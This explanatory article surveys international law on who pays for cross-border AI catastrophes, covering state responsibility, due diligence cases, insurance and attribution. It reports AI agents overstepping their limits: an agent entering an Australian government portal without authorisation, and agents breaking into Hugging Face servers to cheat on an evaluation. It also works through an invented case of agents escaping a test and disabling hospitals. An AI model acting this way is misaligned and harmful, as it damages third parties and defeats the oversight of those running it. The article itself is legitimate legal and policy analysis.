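# International Liability for Cross-Border AI Catastrophes

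## How AI harm crosses borders and who can be asked to pay

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the American company OpenAI acknowledged that an AI agent it was running in internal training and evaluation had entered an Australian government portal for health statistics without authorisation in June 2026. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. If the agent had shut down hospital computers instead of reading statistics, Australians would have needed to know who abroad owed them compensation and how to collect it.

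International liability for cross-border AI catastrophes is the set of legal rules that would determine who must pay when AI causes very large damage across borders. No treaty in force deals specifically with the subject, and the treaty proposals that appeared in 2026 are not binding. The existing options are older regimes, which states built for reactor accidents, oil spills, falling satellites and wars, and the ordinary courts of each country. The potential defendants are mostly frontier AI developers (the companies or other bodies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) and the states that host or supervise them.

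### How the harm travels

In every cross-border claim, large or small, a court must decide whether it can hear the case and whose law applies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a small example, in which an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but if it had, the court would have had to answer both questions.

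Other harm passes through a chain of companies. Tran's example is a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's Llama models. These models are open-weight, meaning Meta publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter them. If the chatbot gives patients wrong advice, the local firm is the obvious defendant, but the law is unsettled on whether Meta owes anything. An error in the base model can also appear in many products in many countries at once, each with a different local firm as the obvious defendant.

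An agent that acts over the internet can cause harm in another country without such a chain. The developer may never have offered a product there, and the victims have no contract with the developer and may not have heard of it.

Tran argues that cross-border harms are inherent in how companies make and distribute AI, and that they will become more frequent and more severe. The paper is conceptual and includes no count of incidents, so Tran bases the forecast on the structure of the industry, in which training, hosting, adaptation and use often happen in different countries. That structure is hard to dispute, but it gives little indication of how soon a catastrophe might come.

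Tran also borrows the scholar Louis W. Pauly's method of sorting risks by how complex they are and how long the response takes. A reactor accident is relatively simple because the site and the operator are known, although the harm may take decades to appear. An attack on critical infrastructure is complex and fast. In such emergencies, governments tend to improvise and act alone, and their measures may conflict across borders. An AI catastrophe could easily be of this type, which is one reason to be cautious about treating nuclear law as the model for AI.

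### Three legal bases for payment

A claimant seeking compensation from abroad can argue that a state broke a rule of international law (state responsibility), that a state must pay even though it broke no rule (state liability without fault), or that a private party owes damages under national law or a treaty (civil liability).

**State responsibility** is a state's duty to repair the harm caused by its own breach of international law. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, adopted the general rules in 2001 (Centre for International Law, *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it. Conduct includes omissions, so a government can be in breach by failing to act.

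Engineers and lawyers use the word "attribution" differently, which causes confusion. Technical attribution means using logs and other evidence to find which system or person did an act. Legal attribution means finding that conduct counts in law as the conduct of a state. Even if investigators proved beyond doubt that a company's AI agent crashed a power grid, that alone would not make the crash an act of the company's home state. A private company's acts become the state's own only in a few situations, such as when the company exercises governmental authority granted by law, when the state instructs, directs or controls the conduct, or when the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

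In most AI cases, the claim would have to be that the government itself failed to supervise. Tribunals judge a state's duty to prevent harm by due diligence, a standard of reasonable effort. If a state meets this standard and harm still occurs, it has broken no rule and owes nothing on this basis.

If the claim succeeds, Article 31 obliges the responsible state to make full reparation. Article 36 requires compensation for any financially assessable damage, including proven loss of profits, and the articles set no ceiling. They reduce the award if the victim's own negligence contributed to the injury, which could matter for a hospital that had left known security holes open. The responsible state ordinarily owes the compensation to another state, and the articles do not oblige that state to pass the money on to the people who suffered the loss.

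**State liability without fault** is a state's duty to compensate for harm even when it broke no rule. The International Law Commission made this a separate topic on its agenda in 1978, because its work on wrongful acts left out lawful, careful activities that still injure neighbours. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, writes that Roberto Ago, who led the earlier work, cited space and nuclear activities as the standard cases and thought that responsibility for risk rested on an entirely different basis. According to a United Nations drafting paper on the topic, the state where the activity takes place may continue it "at its own risk".

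The attempt to turn that idea into a general rule failed for reasons that are relevant to AI. Julio Barbosa, who led work on the topic from 1985 to 1996, first proposed that the state itself should be strictly liable. Opponents replied that the activities were lawful, so there was no reason to hold the state liable. Barbosa then proposed splitting liability, so that the state would be liable for failures of due diligence and the operator would pay for the harm without proof of a wrongful act.

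Another dispute concerned states that host an activity they do not control. Pemmaraju, who succeeded Barbosa, cites the example of the Bhopal disaster, a gas leak in India at a chemical plant that Union Carbide managed from the United States. Barbosa proposed in 1989 that a state should be accountable only if "it knew or had means of knowing" about the risky activity. A later draft presumed that knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary. Many developing countries, which were growing with the help of foreign multinationals, found this unfair. A country that rents out data-centre space to a foreign AI company is in much the same position, because its officials may not know what is running on the machines and may have little ability to find out.

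Binding international law makes states liable without fault only in narrow cases. The clear example is the 1972 Space Liability Convention, under which a state that launches an object into space bears absolute liability for damage the object causes on the ground. Absolute liability means that the state is liable even if it was not at fault, and that it has almost no defences. No equivalent rule covers damage caused by software.

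**Civil liability** is the duty of a private party, such as a company, to compensate victims under national law or a treaty. In many national systems the victim must prove negligence, which is hard when the evidence consists of the developer's own logs and even the people who trained the model struggle to explain its behaviour. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove negligence but must still prove causation, and the defendant can raise some defences.

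Some treaties add channelling, a rule that places all liability for an accident on one named party and bars claims against others. Under the nuclear conventions that party is the operator of the reactor, so victims know whom to sue and insurers know whom to cover. The drawback, which Germany and Austria raised when states were drafting the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, is that one party may owe more than it can pay while others who were careless escape liability.

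For AI, the hard part is deciding who should be liable. A reactor has one operator, usually a large one. An AI system may have a developer, a cloud host, a firm that adapted the model and a firm that deployed it, and Tran considers assigning liability correctly among them close to infeasible in practice. That may be too pessimistic for the worst cases. If a developer's own agents do the damage during its own tests, no downstream firm is involved. Tran's objection is much stronger for open-weight models, where the last person to alter the system may be a start-up with no money or someone nobody can identify.

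### How the money reaches victims

A finding of liability does not pay anyone. Three kinds of institution do most of that work.

Insurance is the first source of compensation. Liability treaties often make it compulsory and cap the operator's liability at a sum that insurers are willing to cover. Many of these caps are set in special drawing rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, so that the limit does not depend on one national currency. Insurers such as Lloyd's have begun to sell cover for AI losses. But AI catastrophes are neither fairly foreseeable nor bounded in the harm they could cause, and Tran notes that private insurance works best for risks that are both.

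Compensation funds cover losses that insurance does not. They collect money from an industry or from governments and pay claims out of a common pool, often regardless of fault. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the COVAX vaccine-sharing programme, the World Health Organization and UNICEF ran such schemes for vaccine injuries, reaching people in conflict zones and in countries without working courts or insurance markets. The objection to copying them for AI is that vaccines were a public good in an emergency, whereas commercial companies drive most AI development. A publicly financed fund could leave the profits with the companies and the losses with taxpayers. According to Tran, few scholars want the state to underwrite such a scheme in full unless the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits from it. The argument for government funding is that only governments have enough money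 to cover losses beyond a certain size.

States or the UN Security Council can set up a claims commission after an event to receive and value large numbers of claims under one set of rules. Commissions suit mass harm because they can award standard amounts and require less proof, whereas a court would hear each case separately. But a commission has no money of its own. The one that handled claims from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait drew on Iraqi oil revenue, and a commission for an AI catastrophe would need a payer with similar resources.

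### Why a catastrophe strains every route

The most obvious problem is the size of the loss. A few developers belong to groups rich enough to pay 10 billion dollars, but even they could not cover losses in the hundreds of billions, and most developers are far smaller. A high market value is of limited help because much of it reflects investors' expectations of future revenue, which a catastrophe might wipe out in a day. The remaining cash and data centres may be in a country whose courts will not enforce a foreign judgment. State-backed compensation is also limited. According to Tran, the Paris Convention combines at least 700 million euros of private cover, 500 million of national money and 300 million provided jointly by the member states, for a minimum of 1.5 billion euros. That is among the more generous arrangements states have agreed to for nuclear risk, which they have studied for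 seventy years.

The victims would also be spread over many states. Under Article 46 of the articles on state responsibility, each injured state may claim separately, which is fair but leaves no one responsible for dividing a limited sum. In civil suits, the law of the place where the damage occurred may apply, so one event could fall under a dozen or more national laws with different rules on fault and on what counts as damage. Victims who sued the responsible government in their own courts would face sovereign immunity, which protects a state and its property from other states' courts, with exceptions.

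Most frontier AI developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Those two governments would usually be on the paying side of any scheme and would rarely feel they needed its protection. Both also hold a veto in the Security Council, so it is very unlikely to impose a commission on either of them. Tran expects rivalry between them to push each towards leaving foreign victims uncompensated. States with no AI industry may also hesitate, because a common fund might ask them to pay for other people's risks. Countries have already had this dispute in nuclear law, over whether those with few or no reactors should share the cost of large programmes elsewhere. However, because the AI industry is so concentrated, a treaty ratified only by the United States and China would still cover most frontier developers.

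A treaty that enters into force after an AI catastrophe would not ordinarily cover it. Treaties bind their parties only from entry into force, usually after a set number of ratifications, and under Article 13 of the articles on state responsibility, a state does not breach an obligation that did not bind it when the act occurred. States could still agree afterward to pay, but this would be a political settlement that depended on each state's bargaining power at the time.

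### An invented example

The following case is invented. It supplies one set of facts on which to compare the legal routes.

A company based in State A tests AI agents on servers in State B. The agents escape the test and disable hospital and power systems in twenty other states. Losses total $10 billion, while the company's reachable assets and insurance total $2 billion.

If the victims shared the 2 billion dollars in proportion to their losses, each would recover 20 cents on the dollar, and 8 billion dollars of damage would go uncompensated. Without a rule for sharing, the first states to win and enforce judgments could take everything. The average loss is 500 million dollars per state, so four states with average losses could use up the money and leave the other sixteen with nothing. Response measures would add to the cost. These are the steps that governments and companies take to contain,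 limit or repair damage once it has occurred or is imminent, and regimes differ on who pays for them.

The facts leave open by design whether the company was careless, whether State A had any law on testing such agents, and whether anyone in State B's government knew about the tests. These points could decide a claim under state responsibility, but they would matter much less under a strict or absolute liability treaty, if one existed for AI. Later sections examine how much of the 10 billion dollars the twenty states would recover through each route.

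## State responsibility and the duty to prevent harm to other states

In the invented example, the company can pay only 2 billion of the 10 billion dollars of damage, so the twenty injured states would seek the rest from State A, where the company is based, and State B, which hosts its servers. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, they would have to prove that the state they are claiming against breached an international obligation and that the conduct is legally attributable to it. Both conditions can be met before anyone suffers a loss, but damage matters when an injured state claims compensation.

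A responsible state owes full reparation. The International Court of Justice restated this rule in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), a judgment on what Nicaragua owed Costa Rica. The court repeated a 1928 formula that the responsible state should try to put things back as they would have been without its wrongful act. Where restoration is impossible or too burdensome, the state can pay compensation instead. The sum should match the loss, and the court does not add punitive damages.

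### The government's own failure

A private company's acts are not ordinarily attributed to the state, so victims of a private AI developer would argue that the government breached its own duty to prevent the harm.

The International Court of Justice confirmed this reasoning in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. Some participants had argued that emissions by private companies are not attributable to states. The court replied that this question does not arise, because states must regulate private actors with due diligence and a claimant attributes to the state its own failure to do so. In the AI example, State A would answer for a missing law, a skipped inspection or an ignored warning.

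Much of the evidence of such a failure would be in government files. A party that alleges a fact normally has to prove it, but the International Court of Justice accepts that it can relax this rule when the other side is better placed to establish what happened.

### How the duty developed

International tribunals first recognised the duty to prevent cross-border environmental harm in a dispute about a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter was damaging crops and timber in Washington State. In a 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to pay 350,000 dollars for damage up to the start of 1932 and to let a tribunal decide the rest. In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States a further 78,000 dollars for damage from then until October 1937. Its final decision, in 1941, held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that injures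 another state with fumes, if the harm is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Because the rule covers uses that a state permits, it is relevant to private industry.

The 1941 decision also set operating rules for the smelter and required payment for any later damage, even if the smelter followed the rules, which is close to guaranteed compensation. But Canada had agreed in the treaty that the tribunal could set an indemnity for the damage it found, so the award is weak evidence of what a state that had not agreed to this would owe.

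In Corfu Channel (1949), mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had warned no one. The court said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. It awarded Britain about 844,000 pounds, which Albania did not settle until the 1990s. The case helps claimants in AI cases because Britain won without proving who laid the mines, but they would still have to show what the host government knew or should have known.

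In Pulp Mills (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on the river that forms their border. The court said that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and to keep "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". It declared that Uruguay had breached its duty to notify Argentina properly before authorising the mills, but it found no proof of unlawful pollution and awarded no compensation.

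Costa Rica did get money from Nicaragua. Nicaragua had sent troops into a Costa Rican wetland and dug channels there, clearing 6.19 hectares and, according to JURIST's *UN court* (2018), close to 300 trees. This was an easier case than most AI claims would be, because the state itself did the damage. Nicaragua even accepted that it owed something, up to 188,504 dollars. The court's award was about twice that, and about 5 percent of what Costa Rica had asked for:

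| Claim | Requested (US$) | Awarded (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage, including restoration | 2,881,000 | 123,000 |
| Costs and expenses | 3,831,000 | 236,000 |
| Interest before judgment | 502,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 7,214,000 | 379,000 |

The court checked the claims item by item. It refused compensation for the regular salaries of officials because Costa Rica had not shown any extraordinary expense. It rejected the cost of satellite images when the invoices did not identify the area covered, and the cost of equipping two police stations because their purpose was not to monitor Nicaragua's activities. It also rejected the environmental claim for lost protection against natural hazards because Costa Rica had not demonstrated any such loss. A health ministry whose permanent IT staff spent months rebuilding hospital systems after an AI attack could face the same objection to a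 claim for their salaries. Invoiced costs for outside contractors would probably be easier to recover.

The court is more flexible when the nature of the harm makes exact proof impossible. Following the Trail Smelter tribunal, it accepted that an approximate figure can be enough if it is a reasonable inference from the evidence.

ESCR-Net, a human rights network, describes the judgment as the first in which the court set compensation for cross-border environmental damage. Nicaragua paid on 8 March 2018, about five weeks after the judgment but more than seven years after Costa Rica filed the case.

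### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and tribunals give them considerable weight. The climate opinion describes the duty to prevent harm as one of conduct, meaning that a state must use all means reasonably available to it but does not have to succeed. The more probable and the more serious the possible harm, the more the state must do.

In *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, Foster counts seven elements in the court's account of due diligence. A state needs a working national system of laws and enforcement, and it must actively seek the scientific information it needs to assess the risk. International standards, the state's capabilities and the precautionary principle affect how much it must do. It may also have to assess the impact of particular projects and to notify and consult other states.

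The court called the standard for climate change "stringent" because scientific reports have established the risk beyond dispute. It would be hard to say that about an AI catastrophe, since experts still disagree about how likely one is. A claimant could reply that the standard also rises with the severity of the harm, and that new knowledge can raise it further. A diligent regulator would now have to take into account information such as OpenAI's acknowledgement that one of its agents entered an Australian government portal. The most likely outcome is a demanding standard for the known ways that agents can escape a test, and a looser one for dangers that nobody had yet observed.

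On causation, the court held that the claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, and that this standard is flexible enough for diffuse harm. It rejected some participants' argument that climate damage cannot be traced to a particular state, and others' argument that courts should presume the link. A state does not escape responsibility simply because other causes contributed. If several states are responsible, an injured state may claim against one of them alone, and a court can sometimes divide the loss among them.

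In a climate claim, the claimant has to link an event such as a heatwave to human emissions, and then link its own losses to a particular state. An AI claim would also have two steps. Investigators would first have to show that the company's agents disabled the hospitals, which depends on logs that the company may hold. The claimant would then have to show that proper supervision would have prevented this. The second step is likely to be harder, because a court would have to decide what a regulator would have found if one had existed or had looked.

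Foster also discusses a passage about states outside the climate treaties. If such a state does not cooperate in an equivalent way, it has the full burden of showing that its policies comply with customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. She wonders whether this signals a reversal of the usual burden of proof. A reversal would greatly help claimants in AI cases, but no AI treaty with wide membership exists for a tribunal to use as the benchmark.

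### What diligence would require for AI

Corfu Channel did not concern the environment, and Coco and Dias (2024), in *Handle with Care*, trace the no-harm principle to older disputes over weapons, hostile propaganda and the treatment of foreigners. This history would help answer a host state that argued the climate opinion does not apply to software because it concerns the environment. The International Law Commission's articles on prevention cover only physical effects, so they might not apply to purely financial or informational harm. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* notes that general rules of international law already apply to new technologies, so these duties bind states even without an AI treaty.

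Coco and Dias distinguish two duties. The Corfu Channel duty depends on a state's knowledge. They think a state should have known about harm from using AI in situations it was not trained for, because it is well documented that AI can fail in them. A risk of significant harm is enough to trigger the no-harm duty, which covers lawful activities and unlikely but disastrous events.

They then list what a diligent state would do. It would pass laws before allowing the technology to be developed or deployed, and require impact assessments from design to deployment. Independent auditors, ideally from the body that grants the licence, would examine the system before approval. Operators would be able to override the system or shut it down, and people who suffered harm would have access to a remedy.

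Parts of this list probably go further than a tribunal would. Coco and Dias suggest that where nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions, states should avoid machine learning and perhaps return to simpler programs that engineers can verify. Read literally, that would exclude every current frontier model. No major AI power has done this, and a tribunal that asks what effort is reasonable is unlikely to be the first to demand it. The chapter dates from 2021, and much of it concerns AI that governments build, buy or use in war. Its proposals for audits, shutdown controls and prior legislation are easier to apply to a private developer.

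In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) writes that, without a treaty, a state must exercise due diligence to prevent the harm and notify the states that the harm may affect. A diligent state is not responsible for accidents or for the malicious acts of rogue actors. He accepts that notification may not be enough to avert a catastrophe. He also proposes a global rule that the conduct of AI systems must remain traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state. That would help victims find a defendant, but it is not existing law.

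### Would current rules be enough?

No international court has ruled on how a government supervises an AI developer, so any judgment about today's rules is an estimate. Pulp Mills suggests a tribunal would look at whether binding rules existed and whether officials enforced them.

The United States could point to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, because the articles treat the conduct of a state's regional governments as its own. The law makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This last duty is relevant to agents that escape during a company's own tests. But each company writes its own framework, the law requires neither regulatory approval nor an independent audit, and the maximum penalty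 is $1 million per violation. Claimants would also cite the federal executive order of December 2025, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. A tribunal might give the United States some credit for California's law, but probably not enough to decide the case in its favor.

A host state in the European Union would have a better argument. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, and it backs these duties with large fines. But the act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not apply if the agents escaped from a test of an unreleased model.

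Audits would be some evidence of a state's care if the law required them, the auditor was independent and officials acted on the findings. An audit that a company commissions privately is mostly evidence of the company's care.

Voluntary arrangements have less legal value on their own. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 has some, because companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but a purely voluntary accord gives officials nothing to enforce. It can also hurt the host state, since a government that signs a document about the danger of escaping agents would struggle to claim later that it had not foreseen that danger. Chesterman notes that industry standards can help to establish what counts as reasonable conduct in negligence claims. By analogy, a government that let one developer ignore a precaution that all its competitors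 had adopted would look careless.

### When the state did its best

Under a due diligence standard, a government that passes good laws, funds its inspectors and reads every audit owes nothing if the agents still get out, even though the hospitals lose as much as they would have under a careless government. Good regulation makes an accident less likely, but it also reduces victims' chance of collecting from the government if one happens.

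Coco and Dias read the no-harm principle as requiring states to redress significant harm as well as prevent it, so that a breach arises only once the harm has occurred and the state of origin has failed to compensate the victim. On that reading, even a careful state might have to pay. This result is attractive but fits poorly with the court's repeated statement that the duty is one of effort, and Chesterman's view seems closer to existing law. In 2025, the court declined to apply the "polluter pays" principle directly between states without a treaty, but it left open the possibility that forms of strict liability for hazardous acts are developing.

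There are two reasonable arguments for the effort rule, though neither helps the patients or the hospitals. Few governments would agree to cover, without limit, the losses that private companies cause abroad, and a state that had to pay no matter what it did would have less legal reason to regulate carefully.

### The invented example under this route

If State A had no law on testing agents, although its officials knew that earlier agents had escaped, the injured states would have a strong claim. If they could also prove that ordinary supervision would have stopped the test, State A would in principle owe the full 10 billion dollars, less whatever victims had already collected from the company. If the tribunal decided that State A's failure accounted for only half of the damage, State A would owe 5 billion. With the company's 2 billion, the victims would recover 70 percent of their losses.

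Now suppose State A required independent tests, inspected the company and acted on what it found, but the agents still escaped through a flaw that nobody had seen before. State A would probably owe nothing, and the victims would again recover 20 cents on the dollar.

State B's liability depends mainly on what its officials knew. If they had no sign of the tests and few means of finding out, a claim against State B would probably fail. If the data centre had reported the agents' unusual traffic and the government had done nothing, Corfu Channel would be a useful precedent, and a tribunal could make State B pay part of the loss.

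Even a successful claim might yield much less than these figures. If the twenty states proved their losses no better than Costa Rica did, and received the same 5 percent, they would share about 500 million dollars, an average of 25 million each. This is only an illustration, and they might recover a larger share because repair bills for hospitals and power grids are easier to document than the value of a wetland.

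The injured states would also need a court that could hear their claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent to its jurisdiction. If State A had the same policy, the injured states would have to negotiate with it. The Trail Smelter tribunal could award damages only because Canada had signed a treaty that allowed it to.

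## Attribution and the lessons of state cyber operations

So far the argument against State A has been that it failed to supervise a private company, and State A can reply that it made a reasonable effort. That defense would be much weaker if the attack were State A's own act. To show that it was, the twenty injured states would have to establish which AI system did the damage and who was running it (technical attribution), and then that State A is legally responsible for the operator's conduct (legal attribution).

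### When conduct counts as the state's

Article 4 of the 2001 articles, as published by the Centre for International Law, treats the conduct of state organs, such as army units and ministries, as the state's own. Article 5 extends this to companies and other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when they are acting in that role. Under Article 7, the state is still responsible if the organ exceeded its authority or ignored instructions. A government therefore could not escape responsibility by claiming that its military's AI agents had acted without authorization.

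Private conduct is much harder to attribute. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The international lawyer Kubo Mačák treats instructions, direction and control as three separate tests. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The International Court of Justice set a high bar for control in Nicaragua v. United States (1986). The United States had financed and supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held it responsible for that support but not, in general, for the contras' abuses, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

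The International Court of Justice kept to the effective control test in the Bosnia Genocide case (2007). Belgrade had financed the Bosnian Serb forces and paid some of their officers' salaries. According to the court's summary, these forces were not completely dependent on Belgrade, so they could not be treated as a state organ. Bosnia had to prove with fully conclusive evidence that Belgrade had given instructions or exercised effective control "in respect of each operation", and it could not do so for the Srebrenica massacre.

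The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the Tadić case, asking whether a state had "overall control" of an armed group. The International Law Commission (2001) notes in its commentary that the tribunal was dealing with an individual's criminal responsibility and the laws of war, so the case only weakly supports a claim against a state.

The court did hold Serbia responsible for doing nothing to prevent the massacre despite its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, a claim that did not require attributing the killings to Serbia. But it awarded no compensation for this failure, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have averted the genocide.

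A government that funds an AI developer, buys its models and sends officials to watch its safety tests does not come close to having effective control of an attack. Even close involvement in a test might not be enough. According to the commission's commentary, reproduced by the African human rights body IHRDA, Article 8 does not cover conduct that was only incidental to an operation and escaped the state's control. The conduct of an AI agent that breaks out of a test fits that description closely.

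An official apology would probably not change this. In 2005, after Serbian television broadcast a video of paramilitaries murdering prisoners near Srebrenica, the government in Belgrade issued a declaration about the crime. The court treated it as a political statement rather than an admission.

### NotPetya

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 is a good test of what happens when legal attribution is easy. Several governments blamed the Russian military. If they were right, the attack was Russia's own act under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, and nobody has to prove that Russia had effective control over the attackers.

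NotPetya was malware that posed as ransomware. It reached Ukrainian businesses through a tax accounting program and spread abroad through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. Minárik notes in *NotPetya (2017)* that the attackers had collected only about 10,000 dollars in ransom a week after the attack, which suggests that money was not the aim.

The usual estimate of the damage, which comes from the White House, is 10 billion dollars, the same as in the invented example. The six companies on *Wired* magazine's list of the biggest reported losses lost about 2.3 billion dollars between them, less than a quarter of that total. Their losses ranged from 870 million dollars at the drug company Merck to 129 million at the consumer goods maker Reckitt Benckiser. An earlier count by the security firm Cybereason, cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*,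 came to 1.2 billion for all companies that had reported losses by then. Much of the difference may be damage to smaller firms that never published a figure. But a court that rejected Costa Rica's satellite invoices would want more evidence than a White House estimate.

Ukraine's security service was the first to blame Russia for the NotPetya malware, about half a year before Britain did (The Moscow Times, 2018). Britain accused Russia on 15 February 2018, and the United States did the same within hours (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). Australia and Canada also accused Russia that week. Russia denied the accusations.

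The governments published little evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for the 2017 attack. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* equates that phrase with a probability of at least 95 percent. The Centre cited "several indicators" of planning, research and technical skill, according to Wired-Gov's *Russian military 'almost certainly' responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018). The Australian Government (2018) relied on its intelligence agencies and on consultation with Washington and London, so its statement was not fully independent confirmation. Such statements may be enough for diplomacy, but an international court would expect to see the evidence itself, and intelligence agencies are reluctant to reveal how they obtained it.

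A more detailed account came in October 2020, when American prosecutors charged six officers of a Russian military intelligence unit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), four of them had developed parts of NotPetya. The charges, which no court has tested, also describe the kind of harm that the invented example assumes. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost its most important computer systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month.

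The White House had promised unspecified "international consequences". Apart from the charges, the main public response was sanctions. The Russian unit was among the six people and three entities that the European Union sanctioned in July 2020 over several attacks, including NotPetya. EEAS's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* describes the measures as travel bans and asset freezes. An asset freeze stops the owner from using the money but does not pass it to anyone else, so the victims got nothing from it. No government has publicly brought an international claim against Russia for the losses.

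### Does the duty to prevent harm apply online?

Claimants who cannot attribute an attack to a state can instead invoke the duty to prevent harm, but governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm under which a state that knows others are using its territory to commit internationally wrongful acts by digital means should not let them do so. Later UN reports repeated the norm, and one added that a state should take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end such activity.

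By 2023 more than 25 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, had described due diligence in cyberspace as legally binding, according to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023). Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, Britain and the United States did not accept that it was binding, and Canada had reserved its position. The United States had the broadest objection, because it doubted that due diligence was a general obligation in any field. The norm is still voluntary, and when the UN working group debating the issue finished in July 2025, states agreed to continue the talks in a permanent forum.

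The doubters have a reasonable legal case. In the Bosnia judgment, the court expressly declined to decide whether a general duty to prevent other people's wrongful acts exists. Albania had conceded the principle in Corfu Channel, so nobody argued it, and Trail Smelter and Pulp Mills both concerned the environment. States on the other side rely on the broad wording of Corfu Channel, and many argue that a state's sovereignty over its territory carries a duty to protect other states' rights.

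The wording of the UN norm is also a problem for AI claims because it concerns internationally wrongful acts. Only states and a few other bodies can commit these, so an accident at a private company does not qualify. The Corfu Channel formula, "acts contrary to the rights of other States", is broader and would suit the twenty injured states better. They would also benefit from describing the failure of hospitals and power grids as ordinary cross-border damage, although among the states that consider cyber due diligence binding, only Costa Rica and Norway had referred to the principle on such damage by 2023.

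The split matters because many frontier developers are based in the United States. Claimants would have an easier case against a host state such as France or Germany, because they could cite its own published position.

### What AI changes

Two recent cases show which parts of attribution AI makes harder. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody had ordered the break-in. Soumya Awasthi of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, writes in the Hindustan Times that Hugging Face detected the breach and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it with its own test. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that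 its agents were the likely source.

One week is much quicker than the seven and a half months Britain and the United States took to blame Russia for NotPetya. But OpenAI was investigating its own agents, and it published the result. Awasthi objects that this depended on the companies' goodwill and competence rather than on any obligation. The company in the invented example would face claims worth five times its reachable assets and insurance, so it would have a strong reason to say as little as possible.

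Awasthi also argues that autonomous AI breaks the link between deciding on an act, carrying it out and being responsible for it. This is a serious problem for criminal law, which usually requires intent, but less of one for compensation, because OpenAI was running the agents whether or not anyone there wanted a break-in. Autonomy matters most in claims against states, because claimants cannot show that a government instructed an act if nobody did.

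In the other case, people did give the orders. In November 2025, the American developer Anthropic reported that a group it assessed as Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. AI did most of the work autonomously. If China had instructed the group, the AI's autonomy would matter little in law, because a state is responsible for people who follow its instructions, whatever tools they use. But China's involvement would be hard to prove, because Anthropic was reporting on the use of its own product, Beijing rejected the attribution, and no neutral body existed to examine the evidence. Even a proven case might not support a claim for compensation because, as a commentary on Mondaq notes, traditional international law has never expressly prohibited espionage.

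In both cases a developer could check its own records. The developer of an open-weight model may have no records, because anyone can run a copy on their own machines, so investigators might identify the model without knowing who was using it. NotPetya similarly relied on a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had possibly developed and that a group had leaked. The accusing governments blamed Russia, which they believed had used the tool, rather than its suspected maker.

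### Would an international attribution body help?

Researchers have proposed neutral investigators for cyberattacks for some time. In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), Davis and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, suggested a global consortium of independent experts that would publish its findings and have no governments as members. Awasthi wants common standards for AI incidents and cites civil aviation, where states follow shared rules on accident investigation. Chesterman goes further and describes a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly because it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any jurisdiction.

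The aviation model has a drawback when used to decide compensation. Under international aviation rules, accident investigations exist only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, which helps investigators get cooperation. A developer would be far more guarded with a body whose findings could cost it 10 billion dollars. A consortium without governments has a different weakness, because it cannot force a company to hand over its logs.

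An agency with inspection powers looks unlikely for now. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident hotline but did not agree on common rules, and Awasthi reports that President Trump rejected any global scheme. A duty to preserve evidence is more realistic. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers of advanced systems to report incidents and preserve forensic records. Foreign victims would still need a way to obtain those records.

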